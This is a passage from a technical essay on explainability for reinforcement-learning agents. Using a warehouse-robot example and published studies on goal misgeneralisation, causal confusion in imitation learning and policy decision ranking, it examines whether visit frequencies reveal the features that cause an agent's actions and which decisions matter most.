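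"Going right" and "going to the wall" also coincided in training, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was present. The policy and the critic had learned from the same levels but had come to depend on different features. Visit statistics from those levels could not have shown which feature either one depended on.

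Varying the training levels changed what the agents learned. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

A small amount of variation isn't always enough, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the training levels. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. They also prove that such failures are possible whenever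 the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the mistaken one are rare compared with the imprecision of training. If returns lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the cheese in 1 per cent of levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01, and a training algorithm may stop before it removes so small a loss.

This result means that an explainer may easily miss evidence of a wrong goal even when the log contains it. A mouse trained on levels of which 1 per cent were informative sometimes walks past the cheese to an empty corner. The full occupation measure includes those visits, but a filter for the most visited state-action pairs would tend to discard them.

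### Can knowledge of the network replace the missing visits?

It is risky to infer from similar networks which of two inseparable features a network has picked up, because studies of colour and shape have found opposite tendencies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a fixed colour and shape, in one or two stages. They then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 runs per pair. Shape generally had more influence than colour, although both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm.

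Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these choices from an agent's training history. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. This is progress on forecasting what an agent will learn, though they tested only one network design, one kind of maze and one training run per agent. But they fitted the model to choices between objects that separated colour from shape, so it used information from tests in changed environments that visits during training could not have supplied.

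If a policy is small enough, we can also read it directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions about the state. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. For a network too large to read, *ReCCoVER* (2022) searches for similar problems by changing a feature in selected states and then checking whether a policy trained without certain features performs better there.

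### Showing agents in states they rarely reach

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) distinguishes on-policy states, which an agent meets when it follows its own policy, from off-policy states, which it could reach by acting differently, and unreachable states, which no sequence of actions leads to. An agent's good behaviour in on-policy states is weak evidence that it will behave well in the others. Lee reports that a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, failed to generalise after meaningful changes to its input states.

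In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) explain an agent by showing what it does in off-policy states. They run the agent and pause it at a random point. A separate exploration policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps and steers towards states that the agent seldom visits. The original policy then resumes control, and users watch a video of what happens. Because the exploration policy uses only valid actions, the agent could reach every state in the video.

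They tested the method in a simple world of four connected rooms, with a hand-written exploration policy that covered the rooms evenly. Participants watched ten clips of an agent that had trained in one room. They then saw the agent start in a different room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three continuations showed its real behaviour. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Clips shown | Correct continuation chosen | Success or failure predicted correctly |
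|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Moments when the agent was most certain of its action | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Runs from rarely visited states | 36.4% | 69.0% |

People who had seen only clips of the agent's usual behaviour did far worse than chance, so the clips seem to have misled them. One of the wrong continuations showed an agent that always succeeded, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Clips from rarely visited states removed most of this error but brought people only slightly above chance. Each group had only ten participants on this task. In a separate task, other participants predicted whether the agent would succeed, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

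Steering the agent can expand the set of visited states to include every reachable state, but no unreachable ones. In the warehouse with the perfect sensor, no exploration policy could bring either robot to an obstacle with the lamp off. To test that case, someone would have to remove the bulb or feed the state directly to the policy.

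## Under which conditions do frequent states point to the wrong features?

When two features coincide in every state an agent can reach, visit counts cannot distinguish them. Most logs are more informative because features sometimes differ. Even then, the most frequent states can suggest the wrong features, only partly because principal component analysis discards any column that stays constant.

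An analyst can check whether a feature influences an action by comparing how often the feature is on when the agent takes that action and when it does something else. A stricter check conditions on the full state by comparing states that agree in every other feature. The analyst can also intervene on the feature and evaluate the policy again. The first check takes the least work but corrects the fewest errors.

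### Features that are common whatever the agent does

The warehouse robot is in a narrow aisle in 130 of its 190 braking steps, or 68 per cent. A list of typical braking states would therefore show mostly narrow aisles, and a reader could easily conclude that the robot brakes because it has little room. But it also spends 610 of its 810 other steps in narrow aisles, which is 75 per cent. Bayes' rule shows where the 68 per cent comes from:

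P(A = 1 | brake) = P(brake | A = 1) · P(A = 1) / P(brake) = 0.176 · 0.74 / 0.19 ≈ 0.68.

The large number in the numerator is the base rate, P(A = 1) = 0.74, which is a property of the warehouse. A feature that is on in every step, such as "battery connected", would be on in 100 per cent of the braking steps even if it had no connection to braking.

Contrast exposes this error, since 68 per cent against 75 per cent gives no support to the idea that narrow aisles make the robot brake. But it shows a gap of 7 percentage points in the other direction, when the aisle's direct effect is zero. Contrast also doesn't rule out the lamp as a cause, because the lamp is nearly always on when the robot brakes and nearly always off otherwise. Conditioning on the full state removes the gap for the aisle. The robot brakes at both (1,1,1) and (1,1,0) and drives on at both (0,0,1) and (0,0,0), so the width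 makes no difference wherever the log allows a comparison.

### Long waits

An occupation measure counts steps, so one long stop can outweigh many short ones. If every stop in the robot's log lasts ten steps, the 190 braking steps come from 19 stops: twelve at (1,1,1), six at (1,1,0) and one at (1,0,1). Now suppose the twelve stops at (1,1,1) last 100 steps each, perhaps because a forklift has trouble reaching pallets in narrow aisles, and everything else stays the same.

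| | Original log | Longer waits at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking steps at (1,1,1) | 120 | 1,200 |
| All braking steps | 190 | 1,270 |
| Narrow aisle, share of braking steps | 68% | 95% |
| Narrow aisle, share of other steps | 75% | 75% |
| Narrow aisle, share of stops | 68% | 68% |

The association between narrow aisles and braking has changed sign, from 7 points below the other steps to 20 points above them, although the robot's rule is the same. Here the contrast itself causes the error. A significance test that treats the steps as independent makes matters worse, because it puts the new gap about 13 standard errors from zero. The additional 1,080 steps come from the same twelve stops and contain no new decisions about when to stop.

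Long waits also push other states off the list. The share of (1,1,0) in the robot's total time falls from 0.06 to 0.03. If the explainer keeps only pairs with a share of at least 0.05, the only braking state left on the list is (1,1,1), which is in a narrow aisle.

Counting each stop once removes the distortion from waiting, since both logs then have 13 narrow-aisle stops out of 19. But the lamp is still on in 18 of the 19 stops. Conditioning on the full state completely removes the effect of dwell time. The braking probability at (1,1,1) is 1 in both logs (120/120 in the first and 1,200/1,200 in the second).

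### Where a run starts, how the analyst discounts and what the environment does

The features that the discounted occupation measure associates with an action can change with the discount factor γ, even if the robot and the log stay the same. Suppose the robot spends its first ten steps at a wide loading dock and the rest in narrow aisles, with obstacles appearing in a fifth of the steps in both places. Under the average form over 1,000 steps, 99 per cent of its braking happens in narrow aisles. Under the discounted form, the share is γ¹⁰, the weight of everything after the tenth step, which is 90 per cent for γ = 0.99 and 35 per cent for γ = 0.9. An explainer would describe braking as something the robot does mostly in narrow places or mostly in wide ones depending on γ, which the finished policy never receives as input.

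The starting state matters for the same reason. If the robot spent its first ten steps in a narrow aisle and the rest in wide ones, 65 per cent of its discounted braking at γ = 0.9 would happen in the narrow aisle. With the same γ, a state the robot first reaches at step 100 can have at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent, of the measure, so almost any cut-off removes it.

In the loading dock example, contrast solves the problem because braking and driving steps have the same share of narrow aisles at every γ. It stops working when the environment changes where obstacles appear. In the original log, there are obstacles in 60 of the 260 wide-aisle steps and 130 of the 740 narrow-aisle steps. If staff moved some pallets so that these counts became 40 and 150, narrow aisles would make up 79 per cent of braking steps and 73 per cent of the others. This would reverse the sign of the contrast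 without any change in the policy.

For a policy without memory, conditioning on the full state again gives the right answer, whatever the discount factor, starting state or environment. If rare states make that comparison impractical, an analyst can at least recompute the list of features with several values of γ and several starting points, and distrust any feature that appears in only some of the lists. A feature that appears in all of them still may not cause the agent's actions. The lamp, for example, would appear in every list because it follows the obstacles wherever they are.

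### Features that the action itself produces

A brake light on the robot would add a fourth feature, B, which is 1 if the robot braked at the previous step. The original log has 19 stops of ten steps, with some driving after each, so B is 1 in every braking step except the first of each stop, or 171 of 190 (90 per cent). It is 1 in only 19 of the 810 other steps, the first after each stop. Braking turns the light on, but in the log the light looks like a good reason to brake. The rule "brake if B = 1" predicts 962 of the 1,000 actions correctly. As a policy it would be useless, because a robot that set off with the light off would never brake.

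Research on imitation learning, where a network learns to predict an expert's actions from the states the expert visited, has documented this mistake thoroughly. The network has the same kind of data as an analyst with a log. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the network's input includes the dashboard, it may learn to brake when the light is on. Removing the dashboard from the input forces it to learn from the road.

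They tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. For each task, they trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations. One version added the expert's previous action to the observation, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. The other replaced the number with random noise or left the screen unchanged. Networks without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the previous action played worse even though it predicted held-out demonstrations better, so prediction error did not reveal the problem.

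De Haan and colleagues find the same pattern in earlier driving results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past path as an input:

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

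The policy with more information drove worse, even though it predicted better. The numbers of interventions and collisions vary widely, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cause as cleanly as the five designed tasks do.

De Haan and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each feature in MountainCar and the expert's action, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The two features that the expert used scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The previous action, which the expert didn't use, scored 0.654. Ranking features by association would therefore place a feature with no influence above one of the two real causes.

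Conditioning on the previous state and action, a common statistical remedy, lowered all three scores below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that nothing in the current state causes the action. The remedy fails because, under the task's physics, the previous state and action determine the car's current state, so the current features add almost no information. In the warehouse, conditioning on the rest of the current state is enough to separate the obstacle from the brake light, because the first step of each stop has an obstacle and no light, and the first step after it has a light and no obstacle. But these are 38 steps in 1,000, and a filter for frequent pairs is likely to remove them.

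*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that don't receive the previous action as input but can infer it from earlier observations. Its example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. Repeating the previous action is correct at every step except the one where the light changes, and that step makes up a smaller share of the log the longer the driver waits. The paper calls a network that learns to repeat the previous action a copycat.

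They tested for copying by predicting each action from the nine before it. The trained network's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six simulated robots. For a humanoid robot, the mean squared error was 0.018 for the network and 0.693 for the expert. One two-legged walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating its last movement. But networks with two observations earned more reward than networks with one in five of the six tasks, because the earlier observation also supplied useful information such as speed. Training the network to discard information about the previous action, except where it helped to predict the next one, raised the walker's reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert.

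Copying remains a problem in newer systems. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through forests, using about 5.5 million frames from an expert with privileged information. The policy's typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. Lee traced this failure to the policy's reliance on the last command in its input. Replacing that command with one from another frame changed the output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied on its measured velocity instead. The study is a preprint from the company SLING AI, with simulated flights and one training run per recipe, but the contrast between 0.85 and 0.01 is large enough to leave little doubt that this policy responded mainly to its last command.

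An analyst also cannot dismiss a feature merely because the action produces it. In the drone example, the last command is such a feature, and it is the main driver of the policy. On the held-out frames, the last command is typically within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one, so the frames would look almost the same whether the pilot was steering by the camera and the goal or repeating its last command. Contrast therefore can't distinguish the two, and conditioning on the full state can do so only if the log contains enough steps where the action changes.

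Intervening on the policy's inputs does show which features cause its actions. If the subject is a human expert whose policy nobody can evaluate, researchers can intervene indirectly. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of the features, ran it with different subsets and compared the total rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the correct features after tens of runs. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead set the system's starting state, because no earlier action can have affected the features at the first step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes a feature that influences the expert.

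### Features that work only in combination

The robot that sounds its horn when exactly one of two doors is open responds to both doors, but neither is associated with the horn when all four combinations are equally common. Other frequencies don't make the count any more reliable. If the doors open independently, the apparent influence of the left door depends entirely on how often the right one is open:

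| Right door open | Horn sounds, left door open | Horn sounds, left door closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of steps | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| 50% of steps | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% of steps | 20% | 80% | −60 points |

Under the same rule, an open left door can look like a reason to sound the horn, an irrelevant detail, or a reason to stay silent. Comparing steps with and without the horn cannot fix this, because the differences in the table already come from that comparison. Linear discriminant analysis also fails in the middle row, because the average state there is the same with and without the horn.

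Conditioning on the full state shows that both doors affect the robot's action, because the robot always acts differently in two states that differ in only one door. But this requires visits to all four combinations, and when many features might interact, few logs contain more than a small fraction of the combinations.

Intervening also shows that both doors affect the action, provided that the analyst checks each state separately. Changing the left door's value in the policy's input changes the action in all four states, so the door's direct effect is never zero. But if the right door is open half the time, then P(horn | do(left open)) and P(horn | do(left closed)) are both 0.5. The total effect, which averages over the right door, is therefore zero, because opening the left door starts the horn in half of the states and silences it in the other half. An experimenter who randomised the left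 door and reported only the average would wrongly conclude that the robot ignores that door.

### Inputs missing from the log

In the cases so far, the complete table of visits would have corrected every error, given enough visits to rare states. This is no longer true if the policy uses an input that the log omits, such as an unrecorded sensor reading or the agent's own memory. If that input also affects a recorded feature, it confounds the relation between the feature and the action, because it is a common cause of both.

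This happens when the warehouse log omits the obstacle. Obstacles both turn on the lamp and make the robot brake, so the lamp appears to cause the braking. Contrast fails here, and so does conditioning on every feature in the log, however long the log is. Bareinboim and colleagues place observing a variable ("seeing") and setting it ("doing") on different levels of a hierarchy. Observational data can sometimes answer a question about the effect of setting a variable, but only with assumptions about how the variables cause one another.

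Conditioning on more features can make the answer worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The expert observes the robot's orientation, but the imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the orientation and a hidden wind. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. An imitator that uses the compass may learn to turn right whenever it points east, and then walk into walls when the wind changes. In the paper's tests, methods that ignored the confounding had almost no success.

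Tagor and colleagues use a causal diagram to decide which features are safe to condition on. In the maze, they keep position, joint angles and velocities and leave out the compass. Their two new algorithms averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate. Conditioning can therefore work with a hidden input, but it requires a correct causal diagram, and the researchers had built the confounding into these tasks themselves.

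An analyst can get the right answer without a diagram by intervening on the lamp, as long as obstacles still appear as usual. If the hidden input is the agent's memory, the analyst also has to copy its contents into both evaluations so that they differ only in the feature of interest.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, measured how badly confounding can distort rankings based on association. They studied what an agent's actions affect, not what drives the actions. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, tries to identify which parts of an observation respond to the agent. The other parts are distractors. Their simplest construction has a hidden cause C that influences both the action a and a distractor d, while the action influences the next state s:

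a = C + noise, d = C + noise, s = βa + noise.

In this example, C has variance 1, β = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in a and d and 2 in s. The action shares 0.74 bits of information with the distractor and 0.20 bits with the state it controls, so a ranking by mutual information puts the distractor first. If the agent chooses its actions at random, C no longer influences the action, and the association between the action and the distractor disappears.

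Liu and colleagues then built this structure into three simulated robot tasks, each with twelve confounded distractors as well as many ordinary ones. They collected 80 runs under a simple policy and 80 with random actions, and tested whether each feature behaved differently in the two sets. The table gives the F1 score, which is 1 if a method selects all the controllable features and nothing else:

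| Method | No hidden cause | Hidden cause affects actions only | Distractors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with random actions | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Predicting the action from what follows | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.403 |
| Mutual information given the state | 0.498 | 0.456 | 0.499 | 0.455 |

With both links in place, the ranking by mutual information selected an average of 8.5 of the twelve confounded distractors, even though Liu and colleagues supplied the number of features to select. Part of its decline came from disturbing the actions, which alone lowered its score to 0.724. The version that takes the state into account scored poorly even without confounding, so its low score in the last column is not evidence about hidden causes.

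These results apply only partly to explanations. Mutual information is symmetric, so a high value is equally compatible with a feature that causes the action, a feature that the action causes, and a feature that shares a cause with the action. Any ranking by association has this weakness, whichever causal direction the analyst cares about. The remedy of randomising the actions doesn't apply to explanations, because it reveals only what the actions cause. In the warehouse, if obstacles come and go regardless of what the robot does, Interventional Boundary Discovery would keep the brake light, which the robot's rule ignores, and discard the obstacle, the only feature the rule uses.

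## Are the decisions an agent makes most often the ones that matter most?

Explaining an agent using only its most visited state-action pairs relies on two assumptions, that the features of those pairs cause the agent's actions and that those decisions are the ones worth explaining. Researchers have tested the second assumption directly by making agents act differently in some states and measuring how much worse they perform.

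The importance of a decision is how much the outcome would change if the agent did something else in that state, while the importance of a feature is how much it influences which action the agent chooses. One can be high when the other is low. For example, a robot might use the colour of the floor to choose between two equally short routes, so the colour determines a decision that makes no difference to the outcome.

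A common formula for the importance of the decision in state s is

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) traces measures of this kind to work by Torrey and Taylor in 2013, and uses the term "critical" for states where the choice of action has a large effect on reward.

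Suppose the warehouse robot loses 100 points for a collision and 1 point for a stop. With an obstacle ahead and the lamp off, it can either drive on and collide or brake, so the importance is 100 − 1 = 99. In an empty narrow aisle, the importance is 1. But the robot spends 60 per cent of its time in the empty narrow aisle and only 1 per cent in the other state. The formula can also give a state a high score even if several actions are equally good, a weakness that *Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out. If the robot could also steer round the obstacle and lose 1 point, the importance would still be 99, although it wouldn't matter which of the two safe actions the robot chose.

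### Replacing decisions at random

The founding test of visit frequency as a measure of importance is by Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*. Their method needs no access to the inside of the policy:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition for success, such as a minimum reward.
2. Run the agent many times. When a run first reaches a state, decide at random whether the agent will take the default action there for the rest of the run or follow its policy. The probability of the default was 0.2 in most of their tests.
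3. Record whether each run succeeds or fails.
4. Give each state a score for how closely the default action there goes with failure, and rank the states.
5. Build a "pruned" policy that follows the original policy only in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else, and measure its reward.

The scores come from fault localisation, a technique that programmers use to find bugs. It compares the lines of code that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests. Pouget and colleagues use four such formulas. One of them, called Tarantula, can be written as

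score = (d_f / F) / (d_f / F + d_p / P),

where F and P are the numbers of failed and successful runs that visited the state, and d_f and d_p are how many of those runs took the default action there. (Their own notation counts the runs that followed the policy instead. Taken literally, it would put the least important states first, so the version here follows their stated aim.)

For testing a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest driving on as the default action and a crash as the failure. The same choices suit the warehouse robot. Suppose 1,000 test runs give these invented counts:

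| State | Runs that visited it | Default action: failed / succeeded | Policy: failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty narrow aisle (0,0,1) | 1,000 | 100 / 100 | 400 / 400 |
| Obstacle, lamp off (1,0,1) | 100 | 18 / 2 | 40 / 40 |

Many runs fail even when the robot follows its policy in these states, because it takes the default action in other states. The empty aisle scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5, which means no association with failure. The robot takes the default action in the obstacle state in 18 of 58 failed runs and 2 of 42 successful ones, so that state scores 0.31/(0.31 + 0.05), or about 0.87. A ranking by frequency would place the empty aisle above the obstacle state.

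### How much of its policy an agent needs

Pouget and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, on a small grid world called MiniGrid, and on 23 Atari games. The table shows how much of the original policy the agent needed to recover 90 per cent of its original performance when the default action was to repeat the previous one:

| Task | States, fault localisation | States, random ranking | Steps, fault localisation | Steps, random ranking |
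|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In CartPole, the agent can repeat its last push in 78 per cent of its steps and still do almost as well. Most of its decisions are therefore unnecessary, at least when it follows its policy in the remaining states.

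The Atari results are weaker than the columns for states suggest. In Phoenix, the pruned policy had to follow the original in 97 per cent of steps, more than with a random ranking. In six of the 23 games, the pruned policy never reached the target. In 13 of the other 17, it had to follow the original in at least 84 per cent of steps, so for most games the test did not find many steps where the default action could replace the agent's choice.

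Some of the failures come from too few test runs rather than from a bad ranking. The pruned policy takes the default action in any state that the test runs missed. In Boxing, three-quarters of the states it met had not appeared in the test runs, and it recovered only 30 per cent of the original performance. The comparison also slightly favours fault localisation, because Pouget and colleagues report the best of their four formulas at each point, while the random ranking is a single method.

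### Why frequency does well when states are counted

As a baseline, Pouget and colleagues also ranked states by how often they occurred in the test runs. This tests the idea that frequent states are important. The ranking differs slightly from the occupation measure because, by their definitions, it counts the runs that reached a state rather than the steps spent there, and because the agent took default actions in some states.

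The frequency ranking seemed to perform well when judged by the number of states in which the agent kept its policy, but it did much worse when judged by the number of steps. This is because a few common states can account for most of an agent's time, so restoring the policy in those states nearly restores the original policy.

When the default action is to drive on, the warehouse robot needs its policy only in the three braking states, which make up half of the six logged states and 19 per cent of the steps. Restoring the policy in order of visit frequency starts with the two empty-aisle states, which account for 80 per cent of the steps. This prevents no collisions, because the policy drives on in those states anyway. The last braking state, (1,0,1), comes after at least four others, by which time the robot is following its policy in 99 per cent of its steps.

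Counting states can also make a good ranking look worse than it is. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, note that some important states are rare. An agent can follow its policy in many such states and still take the default action in most steps.

In Pouget and colleagues' heat map for CartPole, the pole is most often near the centre, but the decisions with the highest importance scores are those made when it is close to falling. This makes sense because the agent can usually correct a bad push when the pole is upright, while a bad push to a falling pole ends the run. A list of the most visited states would mostly show an upright pole.

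Pouget and colleagues also compared this agent with a weaker one that earned less than half as much reward. The two agents chose the same action in about 80 per cent of the states ranked in the top tenth for importance and in 64 per cent of all states, but they very often disagreed in the most visited tenth. Pouget and colleagues suggest that agents learn the most important decisions first, and that these two differ mostly in lower-ranked states. If so, many decisions that each score low can together separate a good agent from a poor one.

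In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) therefore rank groups of states. They replace decisions at random in many states at once, then use principal component analysis on the results to find states that matter together. In the Atari game Krull, one version of this method beat all the other rankings when measured by steps, and ranking by frequency did poorly. In Bowling, however, ranking by frequency reached 95 per cent of the original reward before any other method, even when measured by steps. These two games suited their method best, so the Bowling result is good evidence that frequency is sometimes a useful guide to importance.

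### From random replacements to causal effects

The random replacements are interventions. Once a run reaches a state, only chance determines whether the agent takes the default action there, so nothing else about the run can explain why one choice leads to more failures than the other. But the Tarantula score looks backwards from the outcome, comparing how common the default action is among failed and successful runs. A causal effect looks forwards:

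P(fail | do(default in s)) − P(fail | do(policy in s)).

The counts in the invented example are enough to estimate the effect. It is 0.4 for the obstacle state (18/20 − 40/80) and 0 for the empty aisle (100/200 − 400/800). These estimates are for a robot that also takes default actions elsewhere, and the effects may differ for the intact robot.

McNamee and Chockler rank decisions by their causal effect on reward, which is the expected reward with the policy's action minus the average expected reward with a random one. In twenty MiniGrid environments with lava, they found that pruned policies based on this ranking did about as well overall as those based on fault localisation. The advantage of their score is its clear meaning.

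Any such score depends on the default action. If the warehouse robot braked by default, replacing its decision at an obstacle would change nothing, and its decisions in empty aisles would matter if it had to arrive on time. When Pouget and colleagues changed the default from repeating the last action to a random one, the share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 22 to 61 per cent in CartPole and from 42 to 96 per cent in Pong, but fell from 97 to 71 per cent in Phoenix. Three games no longer reached the target. Pouget and colleagues conclude that the choice of default doesn't affect their findings because the difference was at most 10 points in most games. But measured by steps at the 90 per cent target, the difference was that small in only 6 of the 13 rerun games that had reached the target with the first default.

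There is also no direct evidence that the rankings help people understand an agent. Neither Pouget and colleagues nor Levin and Chockler ran a user study. Pouget and colleagues rely on research about programmers. Some of those studies found that fault localisation helps programmers, while others cast doubt on whether programmers work through the ranked list in order.

Even a perfect ranking of decisions would not identify the features that caused them. If the IBM explainer selected states by importance instead of occupation, it would show the robot's braking states, but the obstacle column would still be constant, so principal component analysis would still discard it.

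### Importance in newer agents

Later measures of importance differ mainly in what they compare the agent's action with. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures importance by the expected drop in reward after n consecutive random actions. The safety margin is the number of random actions that an agent can take before its loss is likely to exceed a set tolerance. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5 per cent of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47 per cent of the agent's losses. StateMask, which *RICE* (2024) describes, trains a second network to find the steps at which random actions leave the final reward unchanged. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) instead trains an adversary to find the small error in an expert's action that does the most harm.

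Research on language-model agents also separates routine from critical states. According to *Drowning in Routine* (2026), the choice of action makes no difference to the final return on most turns in real runs. *CARL* (2025) trains agents only on their actions in critical states, which it identifies by high entropy, meaning that the agent spreads its choices over several actions. This shortcut would miss the warehouse robot's critical states, because the robot always brakes at an obstacle, so its entropy there is zero.

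An agent's overall success rate can hide failures in rarely visited states. *GUITAR* (2026) studies agents that operate software through its graphical interface. The most visited quarter of states accounted for 51.57 per cent of interactions, so the overall success rate mostly reflected performance in those states.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports more dramatic results, but they are weaker evidence about agents. It fits a simple state machine to records of agents' behaviour and measures how much worse the fit becomes when one state is removed. In one dataset of programming tasks, removing a state with 1.9 per cent of visits completely destroyed the fit. In another, the most important state accounted for 49.9 per cent of visits. The study removed states only from the model and did not change what the agents did.

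Frequency can still be a good first guess at which decisions matter most, if someone checks it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, convert a neural network policy into a decision tree and remove the least visited nodes first. Because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, their method reruns the agent after each cut and rejects the cut if the reward falls too far. This method did better in most environments than pruning by depth or by how uniform the actions at a node were. But the other two methods didn't check the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the visit counts.

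There is also a theoretical limit on how much rare states can matter on average. A theorem in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2020) bounds the return an agent loses by acting randomly in states that it seldom or never visited in N trial runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(2r_M / (1 − γ)) · √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ)) / 2N),

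where r_M is the largest reward and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For eight states, two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 35 after 1,000 runs and 1.1 after a million, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. The average loss depends on both how often a state occurs and how much a wrong action costs there, so a very rare state can be negligible on average and still be the one where the robot hits someone.

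### Choosing which rewards to label

Visit counts have a more natural role in deciding where to collect feedback. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, study an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without rewards. An analyst can pay to reveal the rewards in a limited number of states, and the learning algorithm generally treats the rest as zero. They compared choosing states in proportion to visits with choosing them uniformly at random. With 30 per cent of states labelled, the learned policies earned these average returns:

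| Environment | Chosen by visits | Chosen uniformly | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.9 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 11.8 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −463 | −1,275 | −84 |
| TwoRooms | 0.07 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| FrozenLake | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| TwoRooms-Trap | −47 | −29 | 1.0 |

Choosing states by visits beat choosing them uniformly in the first three environments and did worse in the other three. There is a mathematical reason to expect visits to help. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state times the expected discounted number of visits to it. If the reward in one state changes slightly and the best policy stays the same, the return changes in proportion to the visits to that state, a result that Chaudhari and colleagues cite from Munos and Moore (2002). But the importance of a decision depends on what a different action would lead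 to, so it is not proportional to visits alone.

However, the relevant visits are those of the optimal policy, whereas the recorded behaviour came from a policy that followed an expert about half the time and otherwise acted at random. In CliffWalk, choosing states by how often the policy learned so far visited them raised the return from −463 to −93.

TwoRooms has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, with a reward only at the goal in the second room. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the poor result there to bottleneck states such as the doorway, which the recorded behaviour seldom visits. But the doorway's reward is zero, and the algorithm already assumes zero for unlabelled states, so labelling the doorway shouldn't change what the agent learns. More likely, the labels missed the reward at the goal, which an optimal agent reaches in every run but a half-random one less often.

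Traps are an exception even to the rule about optimal visits. An optimal agent avoids them where it can, but the best sets of labels included them early, because the learning algorithm treats an unlabelled trap as harmless. Learning that a square carries a 100-point penalty changes the reward substantially and can change which policy is best.

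## What happens when visit frequencies enter a Shapley attribution?

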